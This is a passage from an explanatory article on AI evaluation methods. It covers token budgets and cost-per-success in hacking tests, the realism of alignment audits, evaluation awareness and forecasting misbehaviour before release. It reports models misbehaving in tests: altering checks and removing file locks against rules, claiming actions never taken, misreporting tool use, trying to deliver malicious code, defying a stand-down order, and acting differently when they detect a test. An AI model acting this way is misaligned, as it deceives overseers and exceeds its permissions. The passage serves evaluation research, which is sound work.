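The efficiency figures could mislead, because newer models solve harder tasks, and harder tasks take more tokens. So the team repeated the calculation using only tasks that every model could solve. On Cyber CTFs, that left 27 of the 71 tasks, and the token saving fell from three quarters to about 60%. AISI also finds some regressions that averages hide. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

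The difference between reach and efficiency matters a great deal when assessing risk, because if a new model is only more efficient, a determined attacker could already have done the same things with the old one by paying more. A model with greater reach can do things the old one couldn't do on any budget. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes how these changes look on a chart with cost in powers of ten on the horizontal axis. Greater efficiency moves the curve to the left, while new abilities can raise the level at which it flattens out.

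Two models' score curves have to overlap in cost before anyone can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a bigger budget. In OpenAI's chart of results on the ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 scored far above the earlier o1. But the most expensive o3 setting cost about $3,000 a puzzle and used over a thousand times as much computing power as the cheapest o1 setting. Forethought points out that OpenAI never showed the two models at the same cost. An unknown part of the improvement therefore came from the bigger budget.

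### Two hours or fourteen

The budget also affects estimates of how fast hacking ability is growing. AISI normally limits models to 2.5M tokens per task when it calculates time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that this limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. Under that limit, the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

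In July AISI estimated the horizons of the past year's models at a larger budget too. For the most advanced models, the 80% horizon was roughly 2 hours at 2.5M tokens and roughly 14 hours at 50M. The trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If a trend with a doubling time of 4.7 months became 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months. A government that relied on the test with the smaller budget would expect to have more time to prepare than one that relied on the test with the larger budget.

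Part of the reason is that long tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's round examples rise faster than this, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon.

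The 14-hour figure is less certain than the finding that budgets matter. In May the longest task in the suite took a person 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer ones. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with 2.5M tokens. AISI said then that without the low token limit, success rates would be too high to calculate horizons. The July estimates use a statistical method that can still produce a number, but it can't make up for the lack of long tasks. AISI has since built harder tests, including Zero Energy.

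### Who marks the answers?

Telling a model whether its answer is right makes a test easier and sometimes less realistic. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much success rose between a model's first submission and its last. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rose 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

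The effect was largest on the benchmark where feedback is least realistic. A person who asks a model an obscure chemistry question can't tell it to keep trying until it is right. Someone fixing software can at least run the code, and a hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked. The feedback in AISI's hacking tests is therefore fairly realistic, although nobody can say how much it contributed, since those models never ran without it. Assuming such feedback would be much harder to defend for a biological weapon. A novice who follows a model's laboratory instructions may have to wait weeks to learn that a step failed, and still not know which one.

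Even the runs without feedback had some help, because the scorer credited a run if any of the model's answers was right. The model wasn't told which answer that was, and a real user would have to choose among them.

A capability score also depends on how the budget is divided among runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. At the budget cap, splitting the budget raised average success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On FrontierMath it raised average success by only 3 points, and the three newest models in that comparison did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Hard mathematics seems to need sustained work, so it benefits less from fresh starts than exam questions do.

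HealthBench's curve is flat only if the model spends its tokens in one run. Some of the 28-point gain from splitting them across runs may come from grading errors. A small model graded the answers, and on 17% of a checked sample it gave scores at least 0.2 too high on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. It gave scores that were too low about as often, so McFadyen and colleagues expect the errors to cancel out. That works for an average, but picking the best of ten scores favours answers that were graded too generously. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader almost never accepted a wrong answer, so the gain there is more trustworthy.

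The best way to spend a budget can also change as the budget grows, so a strategy that a tester picks using a small budget may be wrong for a larger one. *Interaction Scaling*, a 2026 study of test-time strategies, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, the model solved 80% of the tasks by making independent attempts and keeping the best, and 58% by revising a single attempt in response to feedback. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 78% with independent attempts and 93% with revision.

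### Turning the curve back into a number

People will still want a single figure to quote. METR's catalogue sets out the options, using s(x) for the score an agent reaches after spending x. The five runs from earlier illustrate these options, assuming that tokens cost $1 per million and that a run stops as soon as it succeeds.

| Token cap | Success | Average cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
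| 0.4M | 20% | $0.40 | $2.00 |
| 1M | 20% | $0.88 | $4.40 |
| 2M | 40% | $1.68 | $4.20 |
| 5M | 40% | $3.48 | $8.70 |
| 9M | 60% | $5.88 | $9.80 |
| 10M | 60% | $6.28 | $10.47 |

Evaluations usually report the score at a fixed budget, such as 40% at 5M tokens. This works well if the score has leveled off by then. If it hasn't, the choice of budget can decide which model looks best. *ScienceIDE*, a 2026 benchmark of scientific programming, recorded when agents finished tasks during one-hour runs. After ten minutes, GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.6% of tasks and Claude Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. Fable finished with 67.1% at $7.90 per task, and Astra with 63.1% at $3.56. Both belong on the frontier of score against cost because Fable scored higher and Astra cost less, but a ranking at either ten minutes or an hour would not show this tradeoff.

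Another option is to fix the score and report the budget needed to reach it. In the example, the model needs a cap of 9M tokens to succeed at least half the time. A defender might find this more useful than a percentage, since it shows the budget needed for a given level of danger. But the measure gives no figure for an 80% target, which the model didn't reach at any of the caps, and the budget for 50% success doesn't show what higher success rates would require. METR notes that the measure would be enough if each new model simply did the same work on a smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that what models can do has also grown, so that condition doesn't hold.

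A tester can instead report the plateau score, the level at which more tokens stop helping. Here the score stays at 60% between 9M and 10M tokens, but that may not be a plateau. The growth formula, which compares 10M with 5M, gives 20 / 0.301, or about 66 points per tenfold increase, which is far from flat. With five runs, the score can only move in jumps of 20 points, so a flat stretch may just be the gap between two jumps.

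For curves that keep climbing, METR suggests reporting how much the score rises as the budget grows. In the example, the score rises 40 points between 1M and 10M tokens, or about 12 points per doubling. AISI saw a similar pattern in its hacking tests, where each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Each doubling takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before, so a gain that takes 1M extra tokens at the bottom of the curve may take 25M near the top.

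A slope omits the starting level, so a model that climbs from 5% to 45% has the same slope as one that climbs from 20% to 60%. Extending the line to larger budgets can also mislead. In the example, 40 points per tenfold increase would mean 100% success at 100M tokens, although two of the five runs never succeeded. *When Agents Slow Down*, a 2026 study of long agent runs, rated agents' solutions with Elo scores, the system used for chess players, at budgets from 100,000 to 100M tokens. The solutions kept getting better, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then shrank.

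### What a success is worth

Someone who knows what success is worth can subtract the cost and report what remains. METR expresses this as the score that would be equally valuable if it were free:

U(ŝ, 0) = max over x of U(s(x), x)

Here U(s, x) is the value of getting score s after spending x, and ŝ is the adjusted score. In the simplest version, U is the value of a success times the success rate, minus the average cost. If a success is worth $20, the best cap in the table is 2M tokens, where U is 0.4 × $20 − $1.68 = $6.32. Dividing by $20 gives an adjusted score of 32%. If a success is worth $100, the best cap is 9M tokens and the adjusted score is 54%.

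The runs are the same, so the gap between 32% and 54% comes entirely from an assumption about the prize. A company choosing software can reasonably make that assumption because it knows roughly what a finished task is worth. A safety tester would have to guess what a break-in is worth to a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, and a reader who saw only the adjusted score couldn't correct for the guess.

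### Cost-of-pass

The last column of the table needs no such guess. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of a correct answer as

v = C / R

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is its chance of success. If each attempt is independent, someone needs 1/R attempts on average, and each costs C. When R is zero the cost is infinite. Irregular uses nearly the same figure for hacking tests, dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes.

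In the example, the cheapest plan is to give up on a run after 0.4M tokens and start again, which costs $2.00 per success. Letting each run continue to 10M tokens costs more than five times as much. AISI found a similar pattern on its harder hacking tasks. Cost per success was high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeded, then fell, and rose again as failing runs used up more tokens. An attacker who wants to save money would do well to stop each run at the budget where cost per success is lowest.

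It is a poor place for a tester to stop, because the most expensive successes show what the model can do at its limit. The estimated cost of $2.00 per success is also based on only one success in five runs. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%, which corresponds to a cost per success of about 60 cents to $80.

The runs also need to be independent attempts at the same task. If the five runs had been at five different tasks, the table would look the same, but two of the tasks might be impossible for the model, and retrying them would waste money. This is why Erol and colleagues calculate the cost for each problem separately. They also calculate a frontier version, which uses the cheapest option for each problem, including a human expert. That keeps the figure finite, but a model that can't solve a problem is then assigned the expert's fee as its cost,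 and the figure doesn't show that the model failed.

### How much money before a person does better?

Human experts also provide the comparison in the expenditure horizon, which METR (2026) proposed for measuring how well AI agents can improve AI software. It is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount:

expenditure horizon = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

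The subscripts stand for agent and human, and "sup" means, roughly, the largest x that meets the condition. Suppose that in the five-run example, a hired hacker's chance of success rises by half a percentage point for every dollar, reaching 60% at $120. If the model stays at 60% however much more anyone spends on it, the horizon is $120, and an attacker with less than that has a better chance with the model than with the hacker.

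METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. METR then started six agents from a recent record and spent more than $10,000. Their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000, so even the best agents fell behind people after an improvement of little more than 1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran their final programs, because they had been picking up random variation in training times.

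METR acknowledges that the human side of this comparison is very uncertain. The measure also fails once an agent beats people at every budget, and in that case METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score. In the invented hacker example, a 20% chance of success costs $40 with the person and $0.40 with the model, a ratio of 100. A 60% chance costs $120 and $5.88, a ratio of about 20. The comparison still works, but the result depends on the score the tester picks.

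Both comparisons also test the person and the model separately. A skilled hacker working with a model may do better than either could alone, and measuring the curve for the two together would take a separate experiment with human participants.

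## What is gained and lost when an alignment test is made more realistic?

An alignment evaluation needs a model to behave as it would if nobody were testing it, which is hard to arrange. Testers usually simulate the situation, because nobody wants to give a model a real chance to sabotage something. Many use Petri, a free program from Anthropic in which language models play three roles. The auditor plays the user and makes up the output of every tool, the target is the model under test, and the judge scores the transcript. The auditor works from a seed, an instruction describing the situation to create. In one seed, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode who wants support for reckless plans.

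The judge's score applies to real use only if the target behaves the same way there as in the test.

### How awareness distorts a rate

Let a be the share of test runs in which a model recognizes the test, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and m₂ its rate in the others. The tester sees

observed rate = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₂

If a model recognizes 80% of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest, its observed misbehavior rate is 2%. In real use, where it does not identify the situation as a test, the rate would be 10%. A model that misbehaves 2% of the time in both tests and real use would get the same headline number.

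In an unrealistic alignment test, a model may attack more readily than it would in reality because it thinks its targets are simulated, or hold back because it thinks someone is checking its conduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran 100 simulated hacking challenges at AISI and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra tried in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so the 32% may be too high. Claude Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models also recognized the alignment test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the drop to better alignment.

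A model might also behave better in tests without intending to. Its good behaviour may be fragile and depend on quirks that test prompts share, or the model may be using those quirks to pursue different aims in different settings. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody can tell which is happening by looking only at behaviour inside the test.

So far the distortion may be small for many models. In one set of scheming scenarios, telling each model in a memo whether it was under evaluation or in production made almost no difference to its behavior. Ahlqvist and colleagues also think that current models rarely game their evaluations. But testers would need to check this again for each new model.

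### The task or the environment

AISI's work on older models shows where the suspicion comes from. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They gave Petri a system prompt and tools that imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Then they asked models to compare three sets of transcripts: real Claude Code sessions by AISI staff, simulated sessions with the same tasks, and simulated sessions with a chance to sabotage.

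When the tasks were the same, the models could barely tell simulated sessions from real ones. The most accurate model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. The models picked out the sabotage scenarios much more reliably, and often said this was because the situation was sensitive.

Environment-driven awareness comes from flaws in the simulation that testers can fix, such as an implausible user or a suspiciously convenient tool. Task-driven awareness comes from the situation itself, and removing its cause may remove the test, since testers can't learn whether a model would take an opportunity for sabotage if it never gets one. Task-driven awareness distorts the result less if the same situations come up in real use, because they would trigger the same awareness there. When Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real users, the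 models remarked that they might be in a test about 1% of the time.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. But with reasoning switched on, the possibility of a test came up in 36.3% of runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 17.1% of runs with a preview of Opus 4.5. AISI never saw it come up with GPT-5, but couldn't read that model's full reasoning. Readers need these rates to judge how reassuring the absence of sabotage is.

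In some scenarios, making the environment more realistic does little to make the test more realistic. When Kissane and colleagues tested whether a model would prevent its own shutdown, giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code left the realism win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

### Two imperfect measures

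Testers can count how often a model voices suspicion that it is being tested, or ask it afterwards what the exercise was for. In AISI's hacking scenarios, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when asked, it identified an alignment test in 45% of runs. The 2% is a lower bound on how often it suspected a test, and the 45% is probably closer to an upper bound, since the question may prompt a suspicion the model didn't have while working.

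Voiced awareness of being tested is also fairly easy to reduce without solving the underlying problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced more detailed seeds and a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Together they cut voiced awareness on Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But the developers had used voiced awareness to refine both, and Anthropic says it has no concrete evidence of how much unvoiced awareness fell.

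The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which a judge mistakes the test transcript for the real one. It can detect a model's awareness of being tested even when the model never mentions it, but it has several flaws of its own.

Judges favour whichever transcript they read second. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, simulated transcripts won 30 to 43 percentage points more often in second place than in first. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Ahlqvist and colleagues cancel this out by showing each pair in both orders, but comparing pairs can still make a test look more realistic than it is. In balanced pairs, simulated transcripts beat real ones 28 to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. When the same judge scored each transcript on its own, no simulated transcript had a higher average than any real one. A model at work sees only its own conversation, so scoring transcripts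 one at a time may be closer to its position.

Win rates also depend on the judge's skill. Ahlqvist and colleagues use the target itself as the judge, and in an early version of their experiment ordinary Petri audits had win rates of 66% with Haiku 4.5, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. The seeds and the auditor were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from how well each model detects tests. (At 66%, Haiku did worse than guessing, so it must misjudge what a test looks like.) Differences in win rate between targets are therefore weak evidence of which audits were better made.

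Real transcripts don't always win 50% of their comparisons with other real transcripts. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, ten real coding sessions won only 43% of theirs. Tests that continued those ten sessions won 42%, and tests that an auditor built from scratch won 29%. Measured against 43% instead of 50%, the continuations look almost as realistic as the real sessions.

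Win rates don't always rank designs consistently, which is a further difficulty for a frontier report. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared ordinary Petri audits with audits that ran the target inside a real coding tool. When judges compared each design with real sessions, the ordinary audits had a slightly higher win rate, 15.8% against 13.6%. When judges compared the two designs directly, they preferred the audits in the real tool 59.2% of the time. One design could therefore dominate another under one comparison but not the other, so the report has to state which judge and real transcripts the tester used.

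### What more computing power buys

The main experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues tested whether using more computing power makes a test more realistic. Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor and ran 149 seeds, with up to 30 turns for each. In the refined version, the auditor wrote four drafts of each message or tool result. A copy of the target criticized each draft, the auditor revised it, and they repeated this once. Copies of the target then compared the drafts in a knockout contest and chose the one that looked most like real use.

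| Target | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, refined | Cost per audit, ordinary | Cost per audit, refined | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 | rose |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 | rose |

These are costs to the tester, and the figures for refined audits are estimates that assume efficient reuse of repeated text. The team's own software was less efficient, and its refined audits of Opus 4.8 cost about $79 each. Even at the lower estimated price, running all 149 seeds on Opus 4.8 would cost about $5,000 instead of $215, and the model would still identify the test in 93% of pairs.

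Adding rounds of criticism raised the win rate more than adding drafts. With a single draft and 16 rounds of revision, the win rate on Sonnet 4.6 reached 34%, while extra drafts without criticism barely changed it.

A copy of the target helped to write each test and then judged the result, so the gains might only reflect that model's preferences. To check, the team swapped judges between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a set of coding scenarios, and the refined audits still scored higher than the ordinary ones. The target could also, in principle, steer the test to help itself pass. The team saw no sign of this but didn't investigate it.

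### Different misbehaviour

In the refined audits of every target the team examined closely, harmful requests were less blunt and came later, amid routine work. The targets differed in how they responded to these changes, so their scores for concerning behaviour moved in different directions.

In one seed, the target is the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit this was explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the refined audit, the market looked like any online shop and the customer asked for sellers with solid reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searched, returned a ranked list of sellers, and only objected a turn later. Across all seeds, the number of transcripts in which Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with something it should have challenged rose from 4 to 19. For Opus 4.8, part of the increase came from claiming to have done things it hadn't, such as sending an email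 when it had no email tool.

GPT-5.5's score fell because it had mostly misbehaved under pressure that the refined audits removed. In an ordinary audit about a power station, it found falsified emissions data, alerted the regulator and defied an order to stand down. In the refined audit, nobody gave such an order, no emissions limit had been broken, and a manager was available, so GPT-5.5 reported the problem through the proper channel. Its lower score doesn't show that it is safer than it appeared in the ordinary audits, because the refined audit didn't test it in the same situation.

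An average score would hide all of this. The score also depends on what the judge or detector counts as misbehaviour, and making the test more realistic doesn't fix a bad detector. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 kept its own goal but learned that a harmful successor was going into use alongside it. A detector built to find secret sabotage registered a response in only 12% of runs, which made the model look indifferent. The model had responded in all 60 runs, usually by objecting openly in its report. Scoring erred in the other direction with OpenAI's o1, which seemed to misbehave 40 percentage points more often when it believed nobody was testing it. The entire gap came from a scoring program that counted an empty file, present from the start, as a violation. Testers found both errors by reading transcripts.

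### The same money spent on longer audits

A tester with $20 or $30 per audit could also give the auditor more time. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried this on 50 seeds with three of the targets, raising the limit from 30 turns to 235 and letting the auditor go back and try another approach. Each audit typically produced five to nine separate conversations, or branches. These long audits cost 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as the refined ones, according to the estimates in the table.

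For all three targets, the most concerning branch scored higher on misbehaviour than the refined audit but was much less realistic. Picking the most realistic branch instead still gave less realism than refinement. On Sonnet 4.6, that branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for refinement on the same comparisons. On Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was no better than an ordinary audit. The team picked the Sonnet 4.6 branch using half of the comparisons and scored it using the other half. Using the same comparisons for both would have raised its win rate from 18% to 26%. The most concerning branch was picked and scored without this split, so part of its lead on misbehaviour may be luck in the scoring.

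In the longer audits, the auditor also strayed from its seed instructions. Judges rated, from 0 to 1, how faithfully it carried out each seed. Ordinary audits of Sonnet 4.6 scored about 0.88, but the most concerning branches averaged 0.64, because an auditor that has finished its assigned test tends to try other things.

The three audits of Sonnet 4.6 each rank highest on a different measure, so none is better than another on all of them. The ordinary audit is the most faithful to the seed, with a win rate of 9% for realism and a score of about 0.23 for concerning behaviour. The refined audit is the most realistic, with a win rate of 28%, and scores about 0.35 for concerning behaviour, but it is slightly less faithful than the ordinary audit. The worst branch of the long audit scores highest for concerning behaviour, but it is much less realistic than the refined audit and much less faithful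 than either of the others.

The long audit's lead shrinks when only faithful branches, those that kept to the seed, are counted. On Sonnet 4.6, the most concerning faithful branch scored 0.36, almost the same as the refined audit, and was still much less realistic. The extra misbehaviour on this model therefore came largely from conversations that had departed from the intended test. On GPT-5.5, the long audit kept its lead. Its faithful branches reached 0.37, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary audit, and refinement had lowered the score.

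Which design is better depends on the purpose. The worst of eight branches can show that a behaviour exists, which helps a developer who wants to find and fix it. It doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs, so a report that quotes it as a rate would be misleading.

### When the test never happens

Refinement also causes audits to drift from their seeds, since an auditor can easily make a conversation more realistic by never reaching the suspicious part. For GPT-5.5, faithfulness to the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the drop to GPT-5.5's criticism, as only about 9% of its comments mentioned the specific aim of the test, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A few of its refined audits consisted of routine work until the turns ran out. Realism still improved on the seeds where faithfulness held up, so drift alone doesn't explain the gains.

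Realism can also make a temptation easier to miss. Anthropic found that several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the Petri changes. The transcripts suggested that this was because the opportunities now came later, surrounded by ordinary material, and some models never noticed them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* describes a similar problem. One scenario tested whether a model would use a colleague's password or access token, but in some runs the model never ran a command that would have revealed the credential.

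A low rate of misbehaviour can therefore mean two very different things:

observed rate = share of runs with an opportunity × rate of misbehaviour when there is one

Suppose a model comes across a colleague's access in only 20 of 100 runs and misuses it in 5. It misused the access in a quarter of the runs where it had the opportunity, so a report that gives only the 5% makes it look more restrained than it is. Testers who make a scenario subtler should report how many runs presented the opportunity, or readers may mistake a missed opportunity for good behaviour.

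### Realism without a loss

More realism doesn't always change how much misbehaviour a test finds. Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks in which one of the automatic checks was impossible to pass, and told it not to alter the checks. The model could cheat by altering them anyway or by faking a pass some other way. They ran ten audits of each of five such scenarios. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly.

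This is probably due in part to the kind of temptation each test uses. Faulty checks are common in programming, so testers could make the rest of the scenario more realistic without hiding the faulty check or toning it down. Attempts to prevent a shutdown have no everyday equivalent.

The result is weaker evidence that realism makes no difference to behaviour. With 50 audits in each group, the comparison could easily miss a true difference of ten percentage points. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic version, though the margin of error was large. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when almost certain it is in real use, and at a win rate of 32.8% the judge still identified about two-thirds of the tests.

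Continuation audits make a test more realistic by cutting off a real coding session partway and having an auditor continue it. OpenAI's simulated deployments are similar but larger in scale. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* describes three scenarios in which the audits were about equally realistic, but the rates of misbehaviour ranged from 1% to 94%. The highest rate came from a scenario in which the file that a model needed to edit was locked, and three models got round the lock, or tried to, in 87 to 94 runs out of 100.

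That figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because a programmer might well take the lock for a mistake and remove it. The testers therefore repeated the scenario with a written rule that protected files must stay as they are. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped removing the lock, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs.

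## Can a report say how well test results carry over to real use?

Results from a realistic test may still not carry over to real use. To check, testers have to compare them with evidence from outside the test, and the right comparison depends on the kind of transfer.

| Transfer | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Across models | Do findings about one model hold for the next? | Predict a new model's result from older ones, then test the new model |
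| Across tasks | Do models that do well on one set of tasks do well on another? | Score the same models on both sets |
| From a simulated to a live environment | Does the model act the same when its tools and files are real? | Start the same model from the same points in both, and compare rates |
| From test to deployment | Does the rate in the test match the rate among real users? | Record a forecast before release and count cases afterwards |

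A test can rank models correctly even when its rates don't match those in real use. Suppose two models misbehave in 20% and 10% of test runs, and in 0.2% and 0.1% of real conversations. The test rates are a hundred times too high, but the second model is safer in both settings.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has made the most direct attempt to measure transfer from test to deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about what a tool had returned. The team used the share of replies showing each kind as the forecast of its rate after release. Once the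 new model was released, they ran the same checks on its real conversations.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excludes business customers, coding sessions and conversations with attached files. For two of the models, the team worked out afterwards what they would have forecast. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its March release, improved the simulation after the release, and registered their final forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

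OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where a real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test gave no direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

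The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. A logarithmic scale suits these rates because GPT-5.4's ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and on that scale an error by a factor of two counts equally at both ends.

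On the rates published for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates. That is less impressive than it looks, because common misbehaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare. Reusing the real rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.87.

### The "nothing changes" forecast

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this "nothing changes" forecast, and overall it didn't. They scored each forecast rate p against the K cases they found in N real replies:

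loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The loss is low when the forecast gave the observed count a high probability. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher. That average depends largely on a few common misbehaviours. For lying about tools, the simulation forecast 198 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 207, while GPT-5.2's figure had been 65. For made-up facts, the simulation forecast 127 and the real figure was 322, which was much closer to GPT-5.2's figure of 268 than to the forecast.

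The simulation beat the "nothing changes" forecast on 8 of the 11 rates that moved by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 that moved less. That makes it more useful to a developer who wants early warning of changes, which a forecast of no change can't give. But before release the developer doesn't know which rates will move, so can't know which forecast to trust for a given rate.

The rate in real use also changes over time. For the typical disallowed or misaligned behaviour, rates varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next.

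The advantage over Challenging Prompts also shrank when Williams and colleagues corrected a mistake that had made that method's forecasts look worse than they were. The correction raised the p-value, the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good, from 0.006 to 0.047. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count the result as confirmation.

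### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's real rate was 11.0, so assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

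To find the source of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. If r(5.4→5.2) is GPT-5.4's rate when it replays conversations with GPT-5.2, and r(5.4) is its real rate, then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand bracket is the conversation error. The model and simulation stay the same, so any difference comes from what people were talking about. The right-hand bracket is the environment error. The model and conversations match real use, so any difference comes from the simulation.

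Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and has since fixed the mismatch. Simulation error can also partly cancel the other error, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was faithful.

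Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model live access could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. So a second model simulated the tools' responses for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent, Codex. When that model had little information, the realism win rate was 11.6%. The rate was 49.5% when it had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to online services. GPT-5.4 then misbehaved about as often in simulation as it had in the real sessions. This measures transfer from a simulated to a live environment, but only for one model inside one company.

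Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Replaying its conversations correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

None of this shows that forecasts would stay accurate after a big change in what models can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests.

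### Realism without prediction, and the reverse

The realism win rate and the checks on how test-like a replayed conversation seems both measure appearance. When GPT-5.2 judged whether conversations were tests, it flagged 5.1% of replayed ones, 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of those from conventional tests. By that standard the simulation was almost perfect, yet the same method produced the 21-fold miss. A conversation can look natural even when a difference in the software changes how often the model misbehaves.

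Challenging Prompts are a poor likeness of ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the ones about harassment, while its real rate was 0.06%. But if the distortion is stable from one model to the next, testers can correct for it. Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each kind of misbehaviour,

log q = α log x + β

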